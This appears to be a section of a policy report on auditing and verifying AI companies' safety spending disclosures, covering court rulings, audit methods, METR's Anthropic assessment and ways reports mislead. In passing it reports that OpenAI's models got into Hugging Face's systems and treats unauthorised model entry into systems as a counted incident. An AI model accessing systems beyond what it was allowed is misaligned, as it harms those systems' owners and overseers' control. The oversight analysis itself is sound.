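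Another objection is that companies will meet the reporting requirements and change nothing else. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce made a similar argument against California's climate laws, saying there was no evidence they would meaningfully reduce emissions. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that companies could treat a standard as the most they need to do, and that pressure to publish could discourage a company from looking hard at its own practices.

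"Comply or explain" is a partial remedy. A company whose safety research needs few chips could say so, instead of running pointless jobs to raise its compute share. But companies can write "commercially sensitive" beside every line, so the standard should make a few lines compulsory, such as total safety staff, and require a specific reason for leaving out any other.

### Compelled speech

In the United States, the most serious legal objection is that the government may not force companies to speak. When a court paused another California climate law, SB 261, in November 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce argued that without the pause companies would have been "forced to engage in speech that can't be undone" (CalChamber, 2025).

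On 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on two climate laws, SB 253 and SB 261. The ruling is the best guide so far to which reports a state can demand. SB 253 divides emissions into three groups. Scope 1 emissions come from the company's own operations, Scope 2 from the energy it buys, and Scope 3 from sources it doesn't own or control, such as suppliers and customers. SB 261 requires companies to report on the financial risks they face from climate change.

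| Requirement | How the court treated it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Scopes 1 and 2 | Commercial speech: facts about the company's own operations that matter to investors | Constitutional |
| Scope 3 | Not commercial speech: depends too much on other companies' conduct | Unconstitutional |
| SB 261 | Not commercial speech: asks for predictions and subjective judgements | Unconstitutional |

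The Ninth Circuit compared emissions figures to "product warnings in capital markets", according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). To regulate commercial speech, a state needs a substantial interest and a law that directly advances it. The court applied a much stricter test to the other two requirements and thought California could have used milder methods, such as encouraging voluntary reports.

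Spending, chip-hours and staff numbers look much like Scopes 1 and 2, because they are facts about a company's own operations. Asking whether the company spends enough on safety looks more like SB 261. Collecting figures from a company's suppliers would repeat the problem with Scope 3. The distinction between safety-only and mixed work is the most open to challenge, because a company could argue that the state was forcing it to take sides on what safety means. A neutral label, such as "category A work", and a fixed list of projects would make that argument harder to win.

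A safety report would still be harder to defend than an emissions report. The court relied partly on studies in which compulsory reporting of Scope 1 and 2 emissions cut them by about 7–8%, and no AI company has had to file a comparable report on its safety work. The link to investors is also less direct, since they could take a low safety share as either bad news or good. A legislature that argued that companies mislead people about safety would also need evidence. The court rejected California's similar argument about environmental claims for lack of evidence, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026).

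The same appeals court is now considering xAI's challenge to AB 2013, which also includes a free-speech claim. A district judge refused to block the law in March 2026 (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026). The appeal judges heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that nearly any disclosure law could be at risk if they accept xAI's broadest arguments. In its brief opposing xAI, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, argues that such laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens, because AI companies otherwise control what the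 public can learn about their systems.

The climate ruling is only preliminary, and a lower court must still decide whether Scopes 1 and 2 can stand without Scope 3. If it decides they can't, companies may no longer have to report even the figures that the appeals court thought constitutional. An AI safety reporting law should state that if a court strikes down one line, the others remain in force.

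## Having the figures checked by an outside party

Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026, which is probably the closest a large AI company has come to publishing a usable figure for its safety share. The non-profit evaluator METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and capabilities. Anthropic dropped that check before METR had reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The 6% may still be right, but if a listed company called off the audit of its profits, it could not properly file its annual accounts, and investors would assume the profits were misstated.

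### How an audit tests a number

An auditor can only check a claim that is precise enough to be proved wrong. "We take safety seriously" is too vague, but "in 2026, 5% of our research and development spending went on safety-only work" can be audited if a reporting standard defines the terms. The company's managers make the claim and stay responsible for it, while the auditor tests it against evidence.

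The fictional company with the one-page form based this claim on $300 million of safety-only work in a $6 billion research budget. Its auditor would first decide how large an error would matter to readers (materiality). A limit of 5% of the research budget would be useless because it equals $300 million, so the company could invent the whole safety figure without exceeding it. A limit of 5% of the safety figure is $15 million, and an error of that size would change the headline percentage by only a quarter of a percentage point. An ordinary audit of the company's accounts would therefore give readers little assurance about the safety figure, even though the accounts include all the spending.

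The auditor then studies the company's controls, which are the routines that prevent or catch mistakes. One useful control would be software that blocks any job on the company's chips until someone enters a project code. The auditor might try to start a job without a code, check who can change codes afterwards, and look for a rush of changes in the last week of the year. If the controls work, the auditor can rely more on the records and test fewer individual items.

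Nobody can check every payslip and chip-hour, so the auditor takes a sample. In one common method, the auditor treats the $300 million as 300 million separate dollars, picks some at random, and traces each to the payslip, invoice or computer job it paid for. If the auditor picks 60 and all went to safety-only projects, they can be about 95% confident that the error is below $15 million. If three went to mixed projects, the best estimate of the error is $15 million, but it could plausibly be as high as $37 million, which would cut the headline figure from 5% to 4.4%. The auditor would then test more items or ask the company to correct the figure.

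At the end of an audit, the auditor signs an opinion on whether the figure is right in all important respects. An auditor who finds a serious error that the company won't correct, or who can't get enough evidence, must say so in the opinion. Auditors who sign carelessly risk lawsuits from investors and fines or bans from regulators.

### The records behind a 5% claim

| Part of the claim | Records | What the auditor looks for |
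|---|---|---|
| $150 million of pay | Payroll, project codes, time records | People who did other work |
| $120 million of compute | Computer logs, project codes, suppliers' invoices | Jobs that never ran or served another project |
| $30 million of other costs | Invoices and contracts | Costs that belong elsewhere |
| The safety-only label | Project plans written before the work began, and a list of who used the results | Mixed projects |
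| $6 billion research total | Audited accounts, chip purchases, cloud contracts | Research spending that the company left out |

The company can raise its percentage by overstating safety spending or by understating total spending, so the auditor has to check for both. To test the $300 million in safety spending, the auditor starts with the reported figure and looks for records that support it. To test the $6 billion total, the auditor starts with records, such as a contract for rented chips, and checks that the total includes the cost.

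Compute figures need outside checks too. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) splits this into confirming that the compute auditors can see was used as the company claims, and confirming that no other compute is hidden from them. If a company left a data centre full of capability research out of its logs, the reported safety share would be too high even if every job in the logs had the right code.

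Evidence from an outside party is usually more reliable than evidence from the company itself. EY approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years before Wirecard admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. An auditor of safety spending should therefore ask the cloud supplier directly what it billed, rather than accept the AI company's copy of the invoice.

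The safety-only label is the hardest part to test. An accountant can confirm that a job ran for 10,000 chip-hours, but it takes an AI researcher to judge whether the result also made the company's models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a method. Companies would log every job with its owner, chips, code and data, and a mix of AI and human reviewers would classify it. Any job that improves capabilities would count as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety, so the remaining jobs would be close to safety-only. Companies would publish the results perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be picked. Outside researchers could then object if a supposed safety project looked like product development.

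Dean and Larsen think extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried hard to cheat. They designed the method to verify that a company was slowing its capability research, and its accuracy may suit that purpose better than checking figures on safety research. Their example company puts 64% of its compute into capability research and 4% into other research, including safety. If the possible error is 6% of all compute, it is larger than the company's entire share for safety research. In the blog version of their proposal, they caution that they aren't very confident in any single detail.

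### Limited and reasonable assurance

Companies can buy a cheaper check than a full audit. ISSA 5000, an international standard for checking sustainability reports, allows two levels of checking. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which writes the auditing rules used in much of the world, issued it in 2024. It applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. It can be used with different sets of reporting rules, and by people who aren't accountants if they meet equivalent standards of ethics and quality.

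Under reasonable assurance, the checker gathers enough evidence to state that the figure is right in all important respects. Under limited assurance, the checker does less and states only that they found nothing to suggest the figure is wrong. For the 5% claim, a limited-assurance check might consist of interviews, a comparison with last year, and some arithmetic. For example, the company reported $150 million of pay for 250 safety researchers, and the checker could work out that this is $600,000 each, which matches the average for all its research staff. A reasonable-assurance check would add the sample of 60 dollars and the tests of project codes.

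A limited check would catch a misplaced decimal point but could easily miss relabelling. If the company moved a $100 million project from mixed to safety-only and rewrote its description, the pay, staff and compute figures could all still agree. A standard could start with reasonable assurance for total staff and chip-hours, which are fairly easy to verify, and limited assurance for the classification of projects. It should also set a date for raising the classification to reasonable assurance. The EU had planned to move sustainability reports from limited to reasonable assurance, but it dropped that plan when it cut back the CSRD.

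### Whether checking matters more than the standard

The best evidence that enforcement matters comes from accounting. From 2005 the EU and several other places required listed companies to use International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), a shared set of accounting rules. Many people expected this to improve liquidity, which is how easily investors can buy and sell shares without moving the price. More trustworthy accounts should improve liquidity because investors worry less that the other party to a trade knows something they don't.

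*Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2013) compared share trading across 35 countries before and after IFRS reporting became mandatory. Liquidity improved mainly in Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. All five had also strengthened the enforcement of reporting rules at about the same time. Germany, for example, created a panel to review companies' accounts.

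The study credits enforcement more than the standards for two reasons. Countries that adopted IFRS without strengthening enforcement gained little, even if their legal systems were already strong. And companies in countries that strengthened enforcement had similar gains even if they didn't switch to IFRS at that time. This suggests that a well-written standard for AI safety figures would achieve little if nobody checked the reports, though shared definitions are still useful because enforcers need rules to enforce.

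Outside checks can be costly, as financial reporting in the United States shows. After accounting frauds at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 404 requires managers to assess their controls over financial reporting and requires larger companies to pay an auditor to examine those controls too. In *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010), Peter Iliev compared companies just above and below the size at which the rules first applied. He found that the rules led to more cautious profit figures but raised audit fees and, on balance, reduced the value of small companies.

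A later study was more favourable to the auditor's examination. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) looked at small companies that were exempt from it between 2007 and 2014. They estimated that the exemption saved $388 million in audit fees, but that the companies lost $719 million in earnings because they left weak controls unrepaired. They also estimated that the companies were overvalued by $935 million for a time because investors didn't know about the weaknesses. These figures depend on a model used to estimate which companies had unreported weaknesses. The two studies also cover different periods, and regulators made the audits cheaper in 2007.

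Cost is a weaker objection for the largest AI companies. A $5 million audit of the fictional company's safety figures would cost less than 0.1% of its research budget.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The closest AI has come to a deep audit examined risk, not spending. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw data on training compute, staff numbers, staff surveys and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling this access unprecedented, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

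METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reported that METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable ways to calculate this gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

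Readers can't check much of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was able to list the subjects it had to leave out, but it told readers they had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

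METR also reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in the private version, where it put the central estimate just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators, and thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

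The difference mattered because a doubling was the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone with only the public version could not have discovered that Anthropic was privately less sure.

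Much of METR's approach, including its work with confidential compute and staffing data, would apply to checking spending. Comparing a report's private and public versions would also be useful, because a company might tell its board that safety's share was "3% to 6%" and tell everyone else "up to 6%".

Redactions should do less damage to a spending audit, because an auditor can confirm a percentage without describing the research behind it. The question is also clearer. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies don't yet make standard claims about risk that anyone can clearly verify or disprove. A claim about the share of research spending could meet that standard much sooner than the claim that a model is safe.

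### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

An auditor relies on employees to explain the records and point out what is missing. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI showed how uncertain employees' position can be when they talk to an outside evaluator.

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details of what they had done (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

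The three researchers OpenAI fired denied mishandling information. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate how its models got into Hugging Face's systems. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The three warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and addressed their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups (Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026)).

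Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. A company may need to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, even to a trusted evaluator. But employees who saw these dismissals and don't know what they are allowed to share may stop answering an evaluator's questions.

Financial auditors have more legal support than outside evaluators of AI companies. American law forbids a listed company's directors and officers from misleading or pressuring its auditor. California's SB 53 protects certain AI employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to the right people inside their company, but it does not protect them in the same way if they tell a private evaluator such as METR. A law that required audits of safety figures should list the records and staff the auditor can have access to, and protect employees who answer the auditor's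 questions honestly.

### Levels of AI auditing

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed a scale for how much trust an AI audit deserves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) describes four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors spend a limited time on particular systems and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they have more access and look more broadly at how the company works. At the highest, AAL-4, they check continuously and can detect a company that is trying to deceive them.

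AVERI recommends the first level as a starting point for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The higher levels need methods that don't exist yet. METR's work at Anthropic went well beyond testing one model, but it was still far below the top level because Anthropic could redact the evidence and drop a line of inquiry.

AVERI's assurance levels, like the two in ISSA 5000, describe how hard an auditor looked, but AVERI's scale takes deliberate deception more seriously. That matters if a government wants to enforce a minimum share of compute for safety. A company that would only be mildly embarrassed by reporting 3% has some reason to shade the figure, but if that figure would force it to stop training its next model, it has a reason to hide a data centre from the auditor.

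Access can also fall short of what a company promised. Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Sam Altman had pledged in September that OpenAI would do the same. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the work covered by OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors but judges that the agreements fell short of that pledge. An audit report should therefore state the level of access the auditor had and list what the auditor asked for and didn't get.

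### Who pays, chooses and publishes

| | Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts of a listed American company | The company | A committee of its outside directors | The company must publish the auditor's signed opinion |
| METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic | METR, apart from free use of AI models | Anthropic, by granting access | METR, after Anthropic's redactions |
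| A possible rule for AI safety figures | A fund that large developers must pay into | The regulator, from an approved list | The auditor always publishes the conclusion; the company can redact only supporting details |

The case for the last row comes partly from an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) found that under the normal system auditors reported 7% of factories over the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several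 things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement was due to payment alone. From 2028, Illinois will let AI developers hire their own auditors, which is closer to the system that failed in Gujarat.

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by not taking Anthropic's money, but it still depends on Anthropic for access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence to check the company, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Similar ties might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

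One member of METR's Anthropic team had also discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Financial auditors face stricter limits. An audit firm generally can't audit a listed company for a year if someone from its audit team becomes the company's chief executive or finance chief.

Gyges is right about authority, but METR's record is evidence against the idea that it tells Anthropic what the company wants to hear. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. The August review was also critical. METR has pointed out that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions, which is a good reason not to let the company decide whether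 the auditor returns.

An outside check is also weaker if the company can edit the write-up. When METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text (METR 2026). An audited company should be able to correct factual errors and protect secrets, but the auditor alone should write the conclusion.

### Penalties for false claims

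American securities law already punishes some false claims about AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay the SEC a total of $400,000. Delphia had told clients that it used their personal data in AI models to predict which companies would do well, but it had not built that ability. The SEC also acted against Presto Automation in January 2025, though it did not impose a fine. It found that Presto had misled investors by claiming that its drive-through ordering system no longer needed people to take orders, when most orders still needed human help.

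The case involving the most money concerned a private company. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. They alleged that contractors did the work by hand and that the true automation rate was effectively zero.

None of these cases was about safety spending, but they suggest which safety claims would carry legal risk. "We spent 5% of our research budget on safety last year" is a statement of fact that records can disprove. "We are committed to safety" is usually too vague, and "we will spend 20% over four years" is hard to challenge in court unless the company never meant it. A court would also ask whether the figure mattered to a reasonable investor, and an AI company could argue that spending 3% instead of 5% made no difference to its value.

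The legal risk from a false figure depends on where the company publishes it. If an important statement of fact in a share prospectus such as Anthropic's S-1 is false, investors who bought the shares can generally sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. An auditor that agrees to be named as having certified the figure can also be liable, unless it shows that it investigated properly. A figure in a blog post carries less risk, particularly if the company doesn't sell shares to the public.

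Dean and Larsen would start by putting compute figures in the frameworks that SB 53 requires, then move them to financial filings or another channel with heavier penalties. They expect executives who could be held liable to order more internal checks before signing.

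## Recognising reports that mislead

A report can mislead without containing a false figure, so penalties for false claims don't solve the whole problem. The fictional company with the one-page form could truthfully give its safety share as anything from 3% to 11.7%. Readers need to work out what is wrong with a figure, because the remedy depends on the problem.

| Problem | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
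| The figure is false | A company reports 250 safety researchers, but its payroll shows 180 | An audit, and penalties for lying |
| The figure is true but misleading | The company reports 250 after moving 70 product testers into its safety department | A tighter definition, and extra figures that show what changed |
| Nobody can check the figure | "Hundreds of people across the company contribute to safety" | A precise claim and access to records; until then, readers should treat the figure as missing |

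For outsiders, OpenAI's 20% compute pledge belonged in the last row because they never knew the total amount of compute. Whether a report belongs in the first or second row depends on the reporting standard. If a standard defines safety researchers by what they do, a company that counts the 70 product testers has reported a false number, and an auditor can object. Without a standard, the number is only misleading, and the auditor has nothing to compare it with.

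Researchers have studied several kinds of misleading report in other fields, where the records are better than in AI.

### Relabelling

From 2008, a Chinese company that qualified as a high-tech enterprise paid 15% tax on its profits instead of the usual 25%. To qualify, it had to spend at least 6% of its sales revenue on research if it was small, 4% if it was medium-sized and 3% if it was large. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Many companies reported research spending at or just above the minimum for their own size, but they did not cluster at the minimums for other sizes.

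Some of the extra research was real. But Chinese accounts list research under administrative expenses, along with office salaries and business travel, so a company could reach the minimum by calling some of its office costs research. The researchers therefore checked the other administrative expenses, which dropped suddenly at the minimum. For large companies, the drop was 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify.

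Chen and colleagues then modelled how companies choose between doing more research and relabelling, and estimated that 24.2% of reported research was relabelled. The drop could have innocent causes, such as companies moving money from administration to research or starting to count research they had previously missed. But the tax cut changed reported research more than actual research.

A minimum safety share for AI companies would create the same temptation. If a law required 6% and the fictional company was at 5%, it would need another $60 million of safety-only work in its $6 billion research budget. It could hire more safety researchers, or it could relabel $60 million of ordinary product testing as "reliability safety". As in China, a matching fall in a related expense would be a clue to the relabelling. Reported spending on product testing would drop by about $60 million in the year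 that reported safety spending rose by the same amount, although the same people were still running the same tests.

The one-page form would not show that a project had changed category, because it puts all the company's other research into one total. So a regulator should also ask for a list of every project that changed category during the year, and the cost of each.

Reported figures that cluster just above a minimum would be weaker evidence among AI developers than among companies in China, because there are few large AI developers and three of them could report 6.1% by coincidence. The small number does make enforcement easier, however. In Chen and colleagues' model, relabelling is more costly for companies when a tax authority concentrates its checks on fewer of them than when it spreads the same effort over everyone who claims a tax credit.

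### Improvement on paper only

The Toxics Release Inventory is a public register of the toxic chemicals that American factories and some other sites release. A factory has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a certain amount in a year, regardless of how much it releases. The threshold for most chemicals is 10,000 or 25,000 pounds, depending on the type of use.

Suppose a factory uses 10,100 pounds of a solvent and releases 4,000 pounds of it. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds, releases 3,900, and no longer has to report. The register's total would fall by 4,000 pounds, although the factory's releases fell by only 100.

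Massachusetts makes factories report how much of each chemical they use as well as how much they release, and asks them why they have stopped reporting a chemical. Bennear (2008) used these records in *What do we really know?* to estimate how much reporting thresholds distorted the release figures. Up to 40% of the decline in the state's reported releases may have come from factories that no longer had to report. Anyone using reported releases to sort factories into four groups from cleanest to dirtiest could have put a factory in the wrong group up to 45% of the time. Both figures are upper limits, so the true errors may have been much smaller.

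Factories that do report may also get their figures wrong. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the register with readings from government air monitors. Factories had reported large falls in emissions, but the monitors did not always show similar falls in air pollution.

They also checked whether the first digits of the reported numbers followed Benford's law. In many large collections of real measurements, about 30% of the numbers begin with 1, and each higher digit is less common, down to under 5% for 9. People who guess or invent numbers seldom reproduce this pattern. The figures for lead and nitric acid did not follow it, which suggests that factories were not estimating those emissions accurately. Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014) later found evidence that the lead figures had become more accurate.

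The number of serious incidents is probably the figure in an AI company's report most exposed to this problem. Suppose the fictional company's two serious incidents were down from eight the year before. If it counted every case of a model entering a system without permission in the first year, but only those that caused damage in the second, there could have been eight unauthorised entries in both years. A company could also lower its count by leaving out models that only its own staff use. Scores on a safety benchmark can also improve just because a company's models have become more capable, as the safetywashing study found.

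Readers should be suspicious of an improvement that begins in the same year as a new definition, a new reporting limit or a change in monitoring. They should also look for a record the company does not control, like the air monitors. When OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's systems, for example, Hugging Face could check its own logs. A one-page report has too few numbers for the first-digit test, but an auditor could try it on thousands of time records or invoices.

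### Avoiding hard cases

In December 1990, New York began publishing how many patients died after heart bypass surgery at each hospital, and in 1992 it added figures for each surgeon. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the death rates for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons who took difficult cases would not look bad. But surgeons who examine a patient can see things that are not in the database. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

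Dranove, Kessler and colleagues measured the effect in *Is More Information Better?* (2003), using the records of elderly patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. Earlier studies had looked only at people who had the operation, but Dranove's team also followed everyone who went to hospital with a heart attack. Hospitals have little choice about admitting heart attack patients, so this group included the people surgeons had turned away. The researchers used patients' hospital costs in the previous year to measure how ill they already were.

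| Patients | What changed, compared with other states |
|---|---|
| Everyone who had bypass surgery | Previous hospital costs were about 4–5% lower, so they were healthier to begin with |
| Everyone who had bypass surgery | Deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point |
| Heart attack patients who had also been in hospital the year before | Readmissions for heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 9.4% |

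The rows other than the second suggest that surgeons had operated on healthier people and that some sicker patients missed treatment they needed. Someone who saw only the second row would conclude that the report cards had saved lives.

The report cards also did some good. Teaching hospitals treated a larger share of the sickest patients, which probably helped those patients reach better surgeons. Healthier heart attack patients had slightly fewer readmissions for heart failure. But Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good overall, at least at first. Their data end within four years of the first New York report, so they could not measure any later improvement in surgery.

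An AI company can choose its cases more freely than a surgeon can. The fictional company found 14 serious safety problems before release and fixed 11 of them, or 79%. Suppose tests for deception found four of the 14, and the company fixed only one of those. If it had skipped those tests, it would have found ten problems and fixed all ten, for a success rate of 100%. But its models would have been more dangerous, because the deception problem it fixed would have remained.

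The company could likewise send outside testers the models it expects to do well, or close a research project on a hard problem and start one that will produce papers quickly. To detect this, a reader needs the kind of information Dranove's team had, covering the whole group and not only the cases selected. The form provides part of this by recording that outsiders tested three of the four new models. It should also name the fourth and give the reason no outsider tested it, since it may be the most capable of the four. A rise in the success rate is more convincing if the number and difficulty of the cases have not fallen.

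### Selective disclosure

A company can publish accurate figures on most subjects but omit the most important figures. *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016) looked for this in the environmental reports of 4,750 public companies in 45 countries between 2004 and 2007.

An earlier draft by Marquis and Toffel illustrates the study's measure of selective disclosure with a railway company that causes 27 kinds of pollution. The company appears very open because it publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81%, but those 22 account for only 51% of the environmental damage it does. The measure is the difference between the two percentages, which is 30 points here. On average, each of the five missing pollutants does about four times as much damage as each published one.

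The study found that companies that did more damage were less selective, even though they had more to hide. This was particularly true in countries with many environmental groups or strong political rights. The researchers suggest this is because heavy polluters attract attention and fear being caught. Overall, selective disclosure was not typical. In the draft's estimates, the average difference was slightly below zero, which means companies tended to disclose the more damaging kinds of pollution.

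These results depend on damage estimates from Trucost, a research firm. Trucost worked largely from each company's revenue in different industries, so a company that was unusually clean or dirty for its industry could have the wrong score. The finding is still a good reason to look closely at little-studied AI developers as well as famous ones.

Suppose an AI company tests a model for ten dangerous abilities and publishes nine of the results, leaving out biological weapons. It has disclosed 90% of its results but perhaps less than half of what readers need to know about the danger. Nobody has put a price on each AI risk as Trucost did for pollution, so readers have to judge how important the missing result is. With spending, they can calculate exactly how much is missing. If the fictional company described nine of its ten safety-only projects but left out interpretability, which cost $90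 million, it would have described 90% of the projects but 70% of the spending.

Companies can also select the period, though there is no evidence that Anthropic chose a flattering week for its 6% compute figure.

Omissions are easiest to notice if the reader starts with a fixed list of items the report should cover and marks which are missing before reading the company's prose. Comparing the list with last year's report also helps, because a company may quietly drop a figure when it gets worse.

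### Empty wording

Some reports contain hardly anything that could be true or false. Under the UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015, companies that do business in the country and have a turnover of at least £36 million must publish a statement every year describing what they have done to keep slavery out of their business and supply chains. The Act suggests subjects, such as staff training and checks on suppliers, but does not require companies to cover any of them, and a company can comply by stating that it has done nothing.

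Reviews of these statements have been critical. In 2019 an independent review for the government reported an estimate that about 40% of the companies covered were not complying at all. A 2022 study of 100 listed companies by the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates British auditors, found that about one in ten had no statement, and judged only about a third of the statements clear and easy to read. Counting the published statements would have made the law look far more successful than reading them did.

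An AI company could write, "We continue to invest significantly in safety and work closely with leading experts." Any of its rivals could publish the same sentence, and the company could have published it last year. A much more informative statement would be, "We had 250 full-time equivalent safety researchers this year, up from 210, and turned down 12% of their requests for compute." The word "appropriate" in the EU's code of practice encourages vague answers like the first.

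Readers can easily spot a vague sentence by asking whether it would fit a competitor equally well, or whether any record could prove it wrong. Software can find copied paragraphs by comparing this year's text with last year's. A standard can prevent most of the problem by requiring a number, a date or a named project on each line. It should also let companies answer "none", as the British law in effect does, because "we gave no grants to outside researchers" tells readers more than a page about the company's commitment to partnership.

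### Why ratings can mislead too

Few people will read every company's report, and many will rely on a rating instead. A rating can repeat all the errors in the reports it is based on, especially if the organisation that compiles it, such as the Future of Life Institute, can't verify them. If two organisations rate a company highly after reading the same misleading report, their agreement is not evidence that the company is safe.

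Ratings can also differ when companies have reported honestly. Investors use ESG ratings to compare companies' environmental, social and governance performance. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. The correlation between agencies' credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to fail to repay, is 0.99.

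To find out why, the researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 subjects, such as labour practices and lobbying, and gave each company a score from each agency on every subject the agency covered. They then worked out how much weight each agency gave to each subject. With the ratings in this common form, they could divide the disagreement into three parts:

| Source of disagreement | Share of the total | Example from ESG ratings | Possible example in AI safety |
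|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement: agencies use different indicators for the same subject | 56% | One judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | One judges research effort by staff numbers, another by publications |
| Scope: agencies cover different subjects | 38% | Only one includes lobbying | Only one includes policies on whistleblowing |
| Weights: agencies disagree about which subjects matter most | 6% | One gives labour practices more weight than lobbying | One gives testing more weight than research |

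Most of the disagreement between the ratings came from measuring the same thing in different ways. Agreeing on weights, which people who dislike a rating often argue about, would have removed very little of it. AI safety ratings could easily have the same problem. In 2024, OpenAI would have risen in a rating based on safety publications and fallen in one based on the size of its Superalignment team.

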